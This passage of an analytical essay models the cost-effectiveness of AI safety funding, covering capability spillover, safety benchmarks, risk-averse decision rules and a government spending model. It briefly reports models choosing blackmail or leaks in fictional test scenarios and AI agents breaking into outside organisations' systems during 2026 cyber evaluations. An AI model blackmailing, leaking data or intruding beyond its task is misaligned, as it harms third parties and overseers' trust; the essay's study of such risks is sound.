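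In another comment on the CCM, a reader argued that a project's effect is almost never exactly zero. The team replied that "no effect" means the project averted no disaster, and that adding small side effects, such as missed opportunities, would only add noise. The reader accepted this. The team's reply is a good reason to ignore side effects that are as likely to help as to hurt, but spillover might be harmful nearly every time.

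A simple way to include it is to subtract a separate term:

$$\text{net risk removed} = S - a \times k$$

Here *S* is the expected direct reduction in risk, *a* is the number of days by which the project brings dangerous systems forward, and *k* is the risk added by each of those days.

One can estimate *k* from the safety research the world loses when the deadline moves a day closer. With a 10% baseline risk, Hazem's 5% per doubling means that each doubling of cumulative research removes 50 basis points of risk. If cumulative research grows by 21% a year, it doubles about every 3.6 years, so a year of research removes about 14 basis points and a day removes 0.038. Losing a day could do more harm than this, because governments and companies would also have less time to prepare. The next table gives the acceleration that would cancel the direct benefit of each of two projects, a $1 billion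 program that removes one basis point and the earlier $10 million project that removes a hundredth of one.

| Risk added by a year of acceleration | Risk added per day, in basis points | Break-even for the $1 billion program | Break-even for the $10 million project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 percentage points (Hazem's inputs) | 0.038 | 27 days | 6.4 hours |
| 1 percentage point | 0.27 | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |
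| 5 percentage points | 1.4 | 18 hours | 11 minutes |

Speeding up a large industry by even a day takes a lot of work. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on making AI more capable, or $274 million a day. If a tenth of the $1 billion program is as useful to them as their own research, it brings dangerous systems forward by about nine hours. If each year of speedup adds one percentage point of risk, those nine hours add 0.1 basis points, a tenth of the direct benefit. Spillover would cancel the benefit only if the whole program were as useful for capabilities as ordinary capabilities research. If developers spent only $10 billion a year, the same work would bring dangerous systems forward by nearly four days.

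The harm from a lost day also depends on when it is lost. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' announcement, Ryan Greenblatt allowed that moving through the critical period faster could plausibly raise the risk, even if reaching it sooner did not. On this view, *k* would be small for a technique that speeds up today's systems but is obsolete by the critical period, and could be much larger for one that shortens that period.

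Acceleration can also have an offsetting benefit. If advanced AI is safe and ends the danger of nuclear war, its earlier arrival would avoid some of that danger. Sandberg's inputs for the resilient foods model put the expected loss from nuclear war at about 3.5 basis points of humanity's potential a year, a quarter of the 14 basis points above.

### What safety benchmarks can show about spillover

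Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers measure their effect on capabilities as well as on safety, because intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A method that raises a safety score by making the whole system more capable therefore has a mixed effect on risk.

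Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that researchers test how much their method improves a safety metric, and then how much it improves accuracy or performance on ordinary tasks. Their example is anomaly detection, where a system flags inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it without much gain in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to favour methods like these.

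A donor comparing projects needs the difference between the risk each one removes and the risk it adds. The goal of safety work has also been described as improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, but the project with the better ratio can have the smaller net benefit. Suppose one project removes 1 basis point of risk and adds 0.1 through spillover, while another with the same cost removes 5 and adds 1. The first has a ratio of 10 to 1 and a net benefit of 0.9 basis points. The second has a ratio of only 5 to 1, but a net benefit of 4. The ratio is still useful when nobody can put capabilities and safety into the same unit, which is usually the case.

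In response to the objection that researchers need more capable systems to study some long-term dangers, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that many neglected safety problems could already be studied and that the rest of the field would advance capabilities anyway. But if so, a safety team's contribution to capabilities also makes less difference, which weakens the case for worrying about spillover.

Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues, again including Hendrycks, tested in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined results from a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models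 tend to score as less safe.

| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20% |
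| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first three rows mostly measure capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress. They found it hard to predict from a benchmark's description which group it would fall into, and recommended reporting the correlation for every new safety benchmark.

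Later work suggests that a single correlation can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Official R-Judge scores had a 76% correlation with scores on a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 16%, though it had been 85% with their first nine models.

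Wang and colleagues also found a −44% correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios that gave models the chance to do either, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. This test doesn't measure sycophancy, but the correlation has the same direction as in Ren and colleagues' results. Some safety scores also contain information that capability scores don't. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a 72% correlation between refusing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

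*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that different benchmarks can rank the same models in contradictory ways. It classifies 24 of 40 benchmarks as safety-only. A developer who uses only one of those 24 cannot make the comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for.

These correlations show how capable models score on safety tests, not how much safety research speeds up capabilities, so they don't give a value for *a*. A benchmark could have an 80% correlation with capabilities because larger models do well on it, even if the researchers who work on it contribute nothing to building larger models. Work on a benchmark with a low correlation could still speed up capabilities if it produced a useful training method as a by-product. Estimating *a* would require comparing models with and without the method, and then judging how soon other developers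 would have found it.

### Did learning from human feedback speed up the field?

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers saw this as a way to get AI systems to do what people want, but it also makes the systems more useful and easier to sell.

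Training a model on human preferences can predictably make it more capable in general, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika, because users prefer smarter models across summarization, question-answering and programming. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested modelling lasting human values instead of preferences about tasks. Ren and colleagues found a 79% correlation between MT-Bench scores and general capabilities, which fits this view, since a model can apparently satisfy people's preferences largely by being more capable.

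A defender of training on human feedback can use some of the same evidence. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models, which had no chat training, did better on MT-Bench than many chat models. This suggests the scale of the underlying model matters a great deal, and training on preferences perhaps less. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves noted that search engines, advertising and translation systems already learned from human feedback. Companies had a commercial reason to do the same with chatbots, and probably would have done so without safety researchers.

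There is also a direct safety argument for feedback. A powerful system that misinterprets its instructions could be disastrous, and feedback is one way to correct it. But the evidence on whether chat training makes models safer is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the chat models' confidence was a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

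Disagreement about the spillover term is mostly about how long companies would have taken to develop the technique themselves. If the technique made progress 10% faster and safety researchers developed it a year before companies would have, dangerous systems would arrive about 36 days sooner. At the first two values of *k* in the table, that adds 1.4 to 10 basis points of risk, which the technique's safety benefits would have to outweigh. If companies were only a month behind, dangerous systems would arrive three days sooner, adding 0.1 to 0.8 basis points. Neither paper estimates how far behind companies were, so the papers show that spillover is plausible but not that the technique did more harm than good.

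### Other ways to do harm

Safety research could make developers or regulators too confident. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that this overconfidence would lead companies to release models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, but said the field should watch for a false sense of security later. Their reply gets weaker as more companies form safety teams and cite their results.

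Benchmarks could contribute to this problem. Always answering "unsafe" on R-Judge earns a higher official score than five of the 21 models with valid results in Wang and colleagues' study, even though those five can partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for measuring safety with part of a bias benchmark that the benchmark's creators had included only as a control.

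In a cost-effectiveness model, false reassurance would increase the number of risky systems that developers release. If a project cuts the risk from each system by 10%, an increase of about 11% in releases cancels the gain. The increase should be larger for projects that certify or test systems than for projects that study how AI systems work, since developers are more likely to base a release on a test result.

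A model could represent political backlash as a reduction in other people's chances of success. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of passing a law that would remove 10 basis points of risk, for an expected gain of 0.5 basis points. It also has a 20% chance of turning politicians against the cause, in which case a second, equally useful law loses its 30% chance of passing. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.6 basis points, so the campaign does slightly more harm than good on average. A model that treats each campaign separately would leave out the loss from the second law.

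A project that works can still raise risk overall if it hires people away from more effective work. If a $1 billion program removes one basis point of risk but hires people whose previous work would have removed 0.6, the net reduction is 0.4 basis points. If their previous work would have removed 1.5, the program raises the risk. A commenter on the CCM pointed out that, similarly, spending to reduce risk in 2025 leaves less to spend in 2026, so some of the reduction may only move risk from one year to the next. GiveWell's adjustment for funging covers a related effect, but for other funders' money rather than researchers' time.

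Safety testing can also cause accidents. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. A modeller could add the expected cost of such accidents, which is the number of tests times the chance of an accident per test times the cost of an accident. For example, 1,000 tests, each with a 0.1% chance of causing $50 million in damage, would add an expected $50 million, or 5% of a $1 billion budget. If the agents were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the modeller would also have to add the risk from testing to the total risk of catastrophe.

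### Which models count harm

Most of the models covered so far have no term for the chance that safety work makes the catastrophe more likely. Cotton-Barratt's rule gives the chance that extra money solves a problem, and in the three microdoom models, adding researchers reduces risk by assumption. Denkenberger and colleagues multiply inputs that are all meant to be positive, for both AI safety and resilient foods. The Center for AI Safety accounts for any harm only through its relevance weights.

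Duffy's hypothetical projects include harm, which cancels about a third of the gains in her cautious Project 1, compared with 13% in the CCM. Dickens's 2026 comparison counts only the harm to animals if alignment succeeds. It would need another term to cover research that makes alignment less likely.

Comparing a model that includes harm with one that omits it therefore favours the one that omits it. The next table shows the AI side of Denkenberger and colleagues' survey model under three assumptions about harm. The food side, taken here at the 100 millionth dollar, stays the same.

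| Assumption about AI safety work | Basis points per $1 billion | Advantage of resilient foods |
|---|---|---|
| All effects are good (the original model) | 17 | 6 times |
| 70% good, harms 30% as large (the CCM) | 10 | 10 times |
| 70% good, harms as large as benefits | 6.8 | 15 times |
| 55% good, harms as large as benefits | 1.7 | 60 times |

The CCM's settings for the chance that AI safety work backfires change the comparison between AI safety and resilient foods by less than a factor of two, which is small relative to the other uncertainties. If good and bad effects are almost equally likely, the comparison changes by a factor of ten. The estimate for resilient foods should also include a chance of harm.

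Harm matters most when the estimated benefit is small. Sempere estimates that the AI safety community has achieved between 1 and 200 basis points so far. At Hazem's rate of 0.038 basis points per day, bringing dangerous AI forward by one month would cancel the low end of that range, while cancelling the high end would take more than 14 years of acceleration.

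## Rankings under risk aversion

By expected value, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is as good as saving 10 for certain. Many donors prefer the certain option, and this matters more for AI safety than for malaria nets, because a typical AI safety project will probably achieve nothing. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy examined how much the ranking of causes depends on this preference. She starts with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but choosing the near-certain rescue isn't obviously a mistake.

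### Three things a donor might want to avoid

Some donors are averse to bad states of the world. They care about the overall outcome, whoever causes it, and give extra weight to the worst possibilities. Extinction is usually among these, so these donors will pay more to make it less likely than the expected value alone would justify.

Other donors are averse to making no difference. They compare the world with and without their donation and give extra weight to the cases in which the money does nothing or causes harm. They dislike a project that fails 97% of the time, even if it aims to prevent the worst thing that could happen.

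A third attitude is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose probabilities are uncertain. A donor may accept a known 1% chance of success but refuse one that could be anywhere from 0.01% to 2%.

### Buchak's formula

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, sets out a theory that allows for the first of these attitudes. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

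$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The formula counts the value of the worst outcome in full, because the donor is sure of getting at least that much. It weights each improvement on that outcome by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting at least that improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*, improvements that happen only in lucky cases count for less.

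Buchak's example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The trip is worth at least 2, with an 80% chance of at least 1 more and a 40% chance of a further 3, so its expected value is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. A cautious person might square the 80% and 40%, which gives 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

Squaring is one case of *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, where a larger *k* means more caution. Duffy's report suggests a way to choose *k*. How likely must a gamble on saving 1,000 people be before you prefer it to saving 10 for certain? Someone who maximises expected value will answer 1%. For someone who answers 5%,

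$$1{,}000 \times 0.05^k = 10, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.05} \approx 1.54$$

Duffy treats 5% as moderate risk aversion. When a user of Rethink Priorities' CCM asked how she had decided this, she cited her own intuition and a Twitter poll in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%. This is weak evidence for only one point on the curve, and the power function extrapolates from it to chances of one in 10,000.

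### A good bet that becomes a bad one

In the simplified version used in the discussion of backfire, the CCM's default AI megaproject has a 1.89% chance of a gain of 1 and a 0.81% chance of a loss of 0.3, and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is about +0.0165.

Now apply the formula with *k* = 1.54 to the difference the project makes:

1. The worst outcome is −0.3, so the sum starts there.
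2. The chance of getting at least 0 is 1 − 0.0081, or 0.9919. Raising this to the power 1.54 gives 0.9876, and multiplying by the improvement of 0.3 adds 0.2963.
3. The chance of getting the full gain is 0.0189. Raising this to the power 1.54 gives 0.0022, and the improvement from 0 to 1 adds the same amount.
4. The total is −0.3 + 0.2963 + 0.0022, or about −0.0015.

Risk weighting cuts the weight on success from 1.89% to 0.22% and raises the weight on loss from 0.81% to 1.24%, so the donor should refuse. The project breaks even at a *k* of about 1.43, which corresponds to an answer of 4% on Duffy's test, so a donor who answers 3% would still accept.

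The simplification makes the project look better in one respect, because it counts any change in the risk as a success or a failure. The chance of success is much lower for a donor who counts only catastrophes actually averted or caused. Putera's average for the megaproject is consistent with about 52 extinctions averted and 7 caused in 150,000 runs. At *k* = 1.54, the weighted loss is then 15 times the weighted gain, and anyone who answers more than about 2.3% should refuse. This fits Duffy's finding that a donor who answers 3% should reject every existential risk project she modelled.

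The example also treats every success as equally valuable, although the value of a saved future varies enormously between draws in the full model. It assumes the probabilities are known exactly and leaves out everything else that might happen in the world.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

A donor who cares about the state of the world can use the same formula and reach the opposite conclusion. Buchak compares three programs that each add 1 to expected value, where a disaster is worth −100, an ordinary future 0 and a wonderful one 100. The last column below assumes a 5% chance each of the disaster and the wonderful future, and uses *k* = 1.54.

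| Program | Effect | Gain in expected value | Risk-weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Cuts the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point | 1 | 1.50 |
| Steady increase | Makes the ordinary future slightly better | 1 | 1.02 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Raises the chance of the wonderful future by 1 percentage point | 1 | 0.32 |

Buchak gives work against nuclear war as an example of insurance and colonising Mars as an example of a lottery ticket, while malaria nets come close to a steady increase. She points out that when the programs have equal expected values, risk aversion alone never ranks the steady program first, because a risk-averse donor prefers the insurance.

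Suppose a $1 billion program lowers extinction risk from 10% to 9.99%. A risk-averse donor who ranks outcomes by how good the world is considers extinction the worst outcome, and values the reduction at 1.45 times its expected value. If the donor instead ranks outcomes by how much difference the program makes, averting extinction is the best outcome and has only a 0.01% chance, so the donor values the program at about 1/140 of its expected value.

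With this function, aversion to bad states can multiply the value of a small cut in risk by at most *k*, or 1.54, while aversion to making no difference can divide it by any amount if the chance of success is small enough.

If survival and extinction are the only possible outcomes, a donor who ranks states of the world needs to know only the overall chance of extinction. A project that might backfire but lowers this chance on average is worthwhile however risk-averse the donor is. Clatterbuck warns that such donors should worry more about backfire than expected-value maximisers do, but that requires a further assumption, such as a possible outcome worse than extinction.

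Risk aversion can also count against AI safety work, because nearly all the value in the far-future calculations above may come from an unlikely future of lasting safety. If that future has a 1% chance, raising the chance by one basis point is worth only 13% of the increase's expected value at *k* = 1.54. The donor who pays extra to avoid extinction this century may therefore give little weight to the astronomical far-future estimates.

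Ambiguity needs a separate rule. Buchak uses α-maximin, which averages the lowest and highest plausible expected values with weights of 1 − α and α. An α below 0.5 represents ambiguity aversion. Suppose a risky AI project might reduce risk by as much as 3 basis points or increase it by as much as 1, while a cautious one will reduce it by between 0.5 and 1.5. Both ranges have a midpoint of 1. With α = 0.25, the risky project is worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, and the cautious one is worth 0.75.

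### Seven interventions under six rules

Duffy modelled nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries, campaigns for cage-free hens, two shrimp welfare projects and two existential risk projects. Of the existential risk projects, one is conservative and the other is risky, with a higher expected value but a lower chance of having any effect and less certainty that the effect would be good. She modelled each with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years (near-term) and 10,000 to 100,000 years (long-term).

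Her two rules for difference-making weight harm differently. One adapts Buchak's formula, so an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. The other, weighted linear utility, gives an outcome more weight the larger the harm. Both count an existential risk project as making a difference only if it changes whether a catastrophe happens. A third rule values any reduction in the probability of catastrophe but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of that reduction.

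The table gives Rethink Priorities' scores from October 2023 in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, −3 means a loss of at least 1,000, and 0 means anything between −10 and 10. Units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | No difference, by rank | No difference, by size of harm | Ambiguous effect, mild aversion | Ambiguous effect, strong aversion | Bad states | Bad states plus ambiguity |
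|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-term | 5 | −5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, long-term | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, near-term | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, near-term | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
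| Road safety laws | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The risky long-term project ranks first by expected value and last in four of the other six columns. A longer future raises its expected value but makes it look worse to a donor who fears making no difference, because an extinction caused by the project would then destroy more.

The conservative long-term project does much better, leading all three columns that involve ambiguity because even the pessimistic estimates of its effect are good. But it has a high chance of changing nothing, so a moderate aversion to making no difference puts it below nets. Donors who want to fund AI safety therefore need to know which attitude they hold, because ambiguity aversion is a reason to choose projects with a well-understood effect on risk, while aversion to making no difference may be a reason to leave the field.

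Aversion to bad states doesn't help existential risk projects much here. All four lose a point relative to nets. The exact change is unclear because the scores are whole numbers, but any gain is at most about a factor of two. Hen campaigns keep their score of 3 because the hens' suffering is already one of the bad states and is very likely to be real. Duffy puts the chance that hens are sentient at about 90%, compared with 40% for shrimp.

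Hen campaigns do more good than nets in every column. They were harmful only at the highest level of aversion to large harms that Duffy tested, where a small chance of backfiring outweighed the good in most simulations. As before, their lead over nets falls below a factor of ten if hens have much lower welfare ranges.

The same effect occurs within global health. A road safety lobbying campaign with a 24% chance of success has the same expected value as bed nets, but aversion to making no difference cuts its value by at least half. The power function with *k* = 1.54 also cuts it by more than half, leaving 46%.

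Duffy's model covers one small donation at a single point in time. It leaves out diminishing returns and side effects, uses a simple estimate of the future's value, and relies on guesses for many inputs. She presents the results as consequences of a set of assumptions, not as the real cost-effectiveness of each cause.

### Is it reasonable to weight risk?

Buchak defends risk aversion by arguing that probabilities and values don't determine how to trade a better worst case against a better best case. She thinks people can reasonably differ on this, and that maximising expected value is only one permissible approach.

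Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. She is sure to see 49 new species at one, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at the other. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. Preferring the sure 49 still seems sensible, but the usual explanation, that extra units of a good matter less and less, doesn't apply here.

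A defender of expected value can reply that people usually face many gambles, and good and bad luck tend to average out across them. Buchak's theory allows for this if the donor evaluates the whole series together. The reply is weaker for extinction because it can happen only once.

Christian Tarsney offers another reply. If the value of the rest of the world is uncertain enough, with enough probability on extreme outcomes, the option with the higher expected value can also have at least as good a chance of reaching any given total value. Any donor who ranks states of the world, however cautious, should then choose that option. Buchak accepts this as an exception to her case for splitting donations. The argument doesn't apply to donors who consider only the difference their donation makes, because they ignore the rest of the world.

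### Could caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew accepts Buchak's theory and draws a disturbing conclusion from it. Work to ensure a long happy future may also make a long miserable one more likely, if it secures survival without making life good. His examples include AI safety research that describes the worst uses of the technology and so gives bad actors a blueprint. A sufficiently cautious donor would then do better to hasten extinction than to prevent it. He later retitled the paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

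Pettigrew compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 6ε, where ε is tiny, and raises the probability of a long happy future by 3ε, a mediocre future by 2ε and a long miserable future by ε. The Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of a painless extinction by 6ε and lowers the probability of each of the other futures by 2ε.

Suppose the long happy future has a 5% chance and a value of 100, the mediocre future a 45% chance and a value of 10, extinction a 49% chance and a value of 0, and the long miserable future a 1% chance and a value of −100. These numbers illustrate the argument and are not Pettigrew's. The changes below are in multiples of ε, with *k* = 1.54.

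| Charity | Change in expected value | Risk-weighted change |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Future Fund | +220 | −17 |
| Quiet End Foundation | −20 | +208 |

So the argument holds without extreme risk aversion, but only if the miserable future is very bad. If that future is worth −10 instead of −100, the risk-weighted changes become +121 for the Happy Future Fund and −67 for the Quiet End Foundation.

Even with the original numbers, a project that moved 2ε of probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one would score +327, well above the Quiet End Foundation, which removes the same amount of misery by ending humanity. Clatterbuck similarly says that risk-averse donors should perhaps care more about how humanity persists than about whether it does. Her examples of bad futures include an AI dictatorship and the mistreatment of huge numbers of digital minds. For AI safety, this favours work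 that reduces the chance of such futures over work that only postpones extinction.

Pettigrew also argues that a donor's own attitude to risk doesn't settle what is morally right. He would combine the attitudes of everyone the choice affects, giving more weight to the cautious ones, so his conclusion could apply even to a risk-neutral donor. In the online discussion *Longtermism risk and extinction*, one reader accepts the conclusion for donors who are risk-averse enough but rejects this extension. The reader seems right to be wary of it, because most of the people affected would exist only if humanity survives, and it is unclear how to count the attitudes of people whose existence depends on the choice.

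### The desire to make a difference

Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas criticise difference-making in *On the desire to make a difference*. They argue that a benevolent person wants the world to be better, and that being risk-averse while wanting to make a difference can lead such a person to choose a prospect that is worse for the world.

For example, suppose a coin toss determines how much the world is worth. Without the donation, the world is worth 0 after heads and 10 after tails. With the donation, it is worth 11 after heads and 0 after tails. The chance of 0 is even either way, but the donation raises the other outcome from 10 to 11, so anyone who cares only about the world should give. However, the difference the donation makes is either +11 or −10. At *k* = 1.54, the donor values this at −2.8 and refuses.

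A donor could reply that wanting to have actually helped someone is a reasonable part of a meaningful life. Focusing on one's own effect may also be a practical rule for someone who knows little about the rest of the world. Clatterbuck briefly found difference-making risk aversion plausible but became less inclined towards it. Her work on these models made her more averse to ambiguity. The coin example seems decisive against difference-making risk aversion as a form of pure benevolence, but it doesn't show that donors must be purely benevolent.

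### One donor or many

Suppose 100 donors can each either save 10 people for certain or take an independent 4% chance of saving 1,000. At *k* = 1.54, each donor values the gamble at about 7 lives and chooses the sure 10, so together they save 1,000. If they all gambled, they would save 4,000 on average and have a better than 90% chance of saving more than 1,000. A group applying the same *k* to the combined outcome would value the gambles at about 3,300 lives and choose them over the certain 1,000.

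The objection depends on the gambles being independent. If all 100 succeed or fail together, they have a 4% chance of saving 100,000 people, with a risk-averse value of about 710, so the sure 1,000 ranks higher again. AI safety projects are probably somewhere in between, because they try different methods but all depend on facts such as how hard alignment is.

Donors trying to avert extinction also add to one another's chances of success. At *k* = 1.54, a donor with a 0.01% chance of averting it values the attempt at 0.7% of its expected value. A hundred such donors with a combined chance of 1% should value their joint attempt at 8% of its expected value, and a whole field with a 20% chance should value its attempt at 42%. The same work therefore looks worse when a donor considers a smaller share of it.

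Buchak regards whether to assess risk for "my money" or "our money" as a separate moral question that her formula does not settle. Donors cannot control what others fund, but a donor who wants the group to do well can take those choices as given and hedge for the group. If everyone else funds one approach, a cautious donor has a reason to fund another.

Her theory can also favour splitting a single budget. Suppose each $100 given to either of two charities does 1 or 2 units of good with equal probability, independently of the other charity. Giving $200 to one charity and giving $100 to each both have an expected value of 3. With *k* = 1.54, the first option is worth 2.69 and the second 2.76. Ambiguity aversion favours splitting only if the uncertain probabilities constrain each other, for example because two alignment methods depend on opposite theories, at most one of which can be right.

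Rethink Priorities finds no argument for any one of these theories decisive. It still calculates expected values, but it also plans to calculate risk-weighted and weighted linear utilities and to look for options that do well under several theories. Its 2026 fund model does something similar with eight risk profiles.

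## How much a government should spend: the economists' models

Donors mostly choose between projects while total spending on AI safety stays roughly fixed. A government can change that total, and it already has rules for how much to spend on protecting its citizens' lives. Jones, a Stanford economist, applied those rules to the risk of extinction from AI in a paper he wrote before going on leave to work at Anthropic, an AI company, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*

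### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). If the danger comes within 20 years, paying that much in instalments would take about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim 4% was the right amount.

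The 5% is what removing the whole risk would be worth. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, AI either kills everyone at the end of a period of *T* years or never does. Society spends a share *s* of GDP on safety in each of those years. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected life, which Jones rearranges into

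$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde V$$

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and Ṽ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so if a remaining life is worth $10 million, Ṽ is about 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Both η and δ change as spending rises, so the full calculation needs a formula for the risk. Jones's is equivalent to

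$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right]$$

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ the share of it that money can remove, and ξ the fraction of that removable part that one whole year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline is a 1% risk in ten years, with φ and ξ both at one half. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year and allows for people being older, with less life left, when the danger comes. The optimum is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

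| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
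| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives any weight to people who don't exist yet. The other rows don't depend on any view about the far future, because people alive today would pay a great deal to avoid a small chance of dying.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations. For each one, he drew five inputs from ranges in which every value was equally likely: the risk (0% to 2%), the removable share (0% to 100%), ξ (0 to 0.99), the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million) and the length of the period (5 to 20 years). Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, typically because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4%, and allowing risks of up to 10% raises it to 20.7%.

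These ranges have no long tails, so a few extreme draws can't dominate the average as they do in Rethink Priorities' CCM. But in each run, the government picks the best amount knowing the values drawn. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing them, so the 8.1% isn't quite a recommendation.

### A problem with the units

Some of Jones's figures are hard to reconcile. At the baseline, he values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over ten years. Yet the model's optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year over the same period and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. This spending totals about $134,000 per person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

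The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model sets income over the whole ten-year period to 1, but it enters the value of a life as 180 years of consumption, which should be 18 in ten-year units. With this correction, optimal spending falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5%. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that only about 15% of runs would then justify any spending, and that average optimal spending would be below 1% of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still gave the average as slightly more than 8%.

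The correction doesn't rule out large spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a risk of 5% instead of 1%, the corrected model gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year, again without counting future generations.

The least supported input is ξ, the effectiveness of spending. Jones offers no evidence for his range. In the online discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a commenter asked what he had assumed about the risk reduction each dollar buys. His baseline is very pessimistic about this. It assumes that half of a 1% risk can be removed, and that spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove half of that portion, or 25 basis points. That is more than $1 trillion per basis point, about 20,000 times the $60 million implied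 by Denkenberger and colleagues' model.

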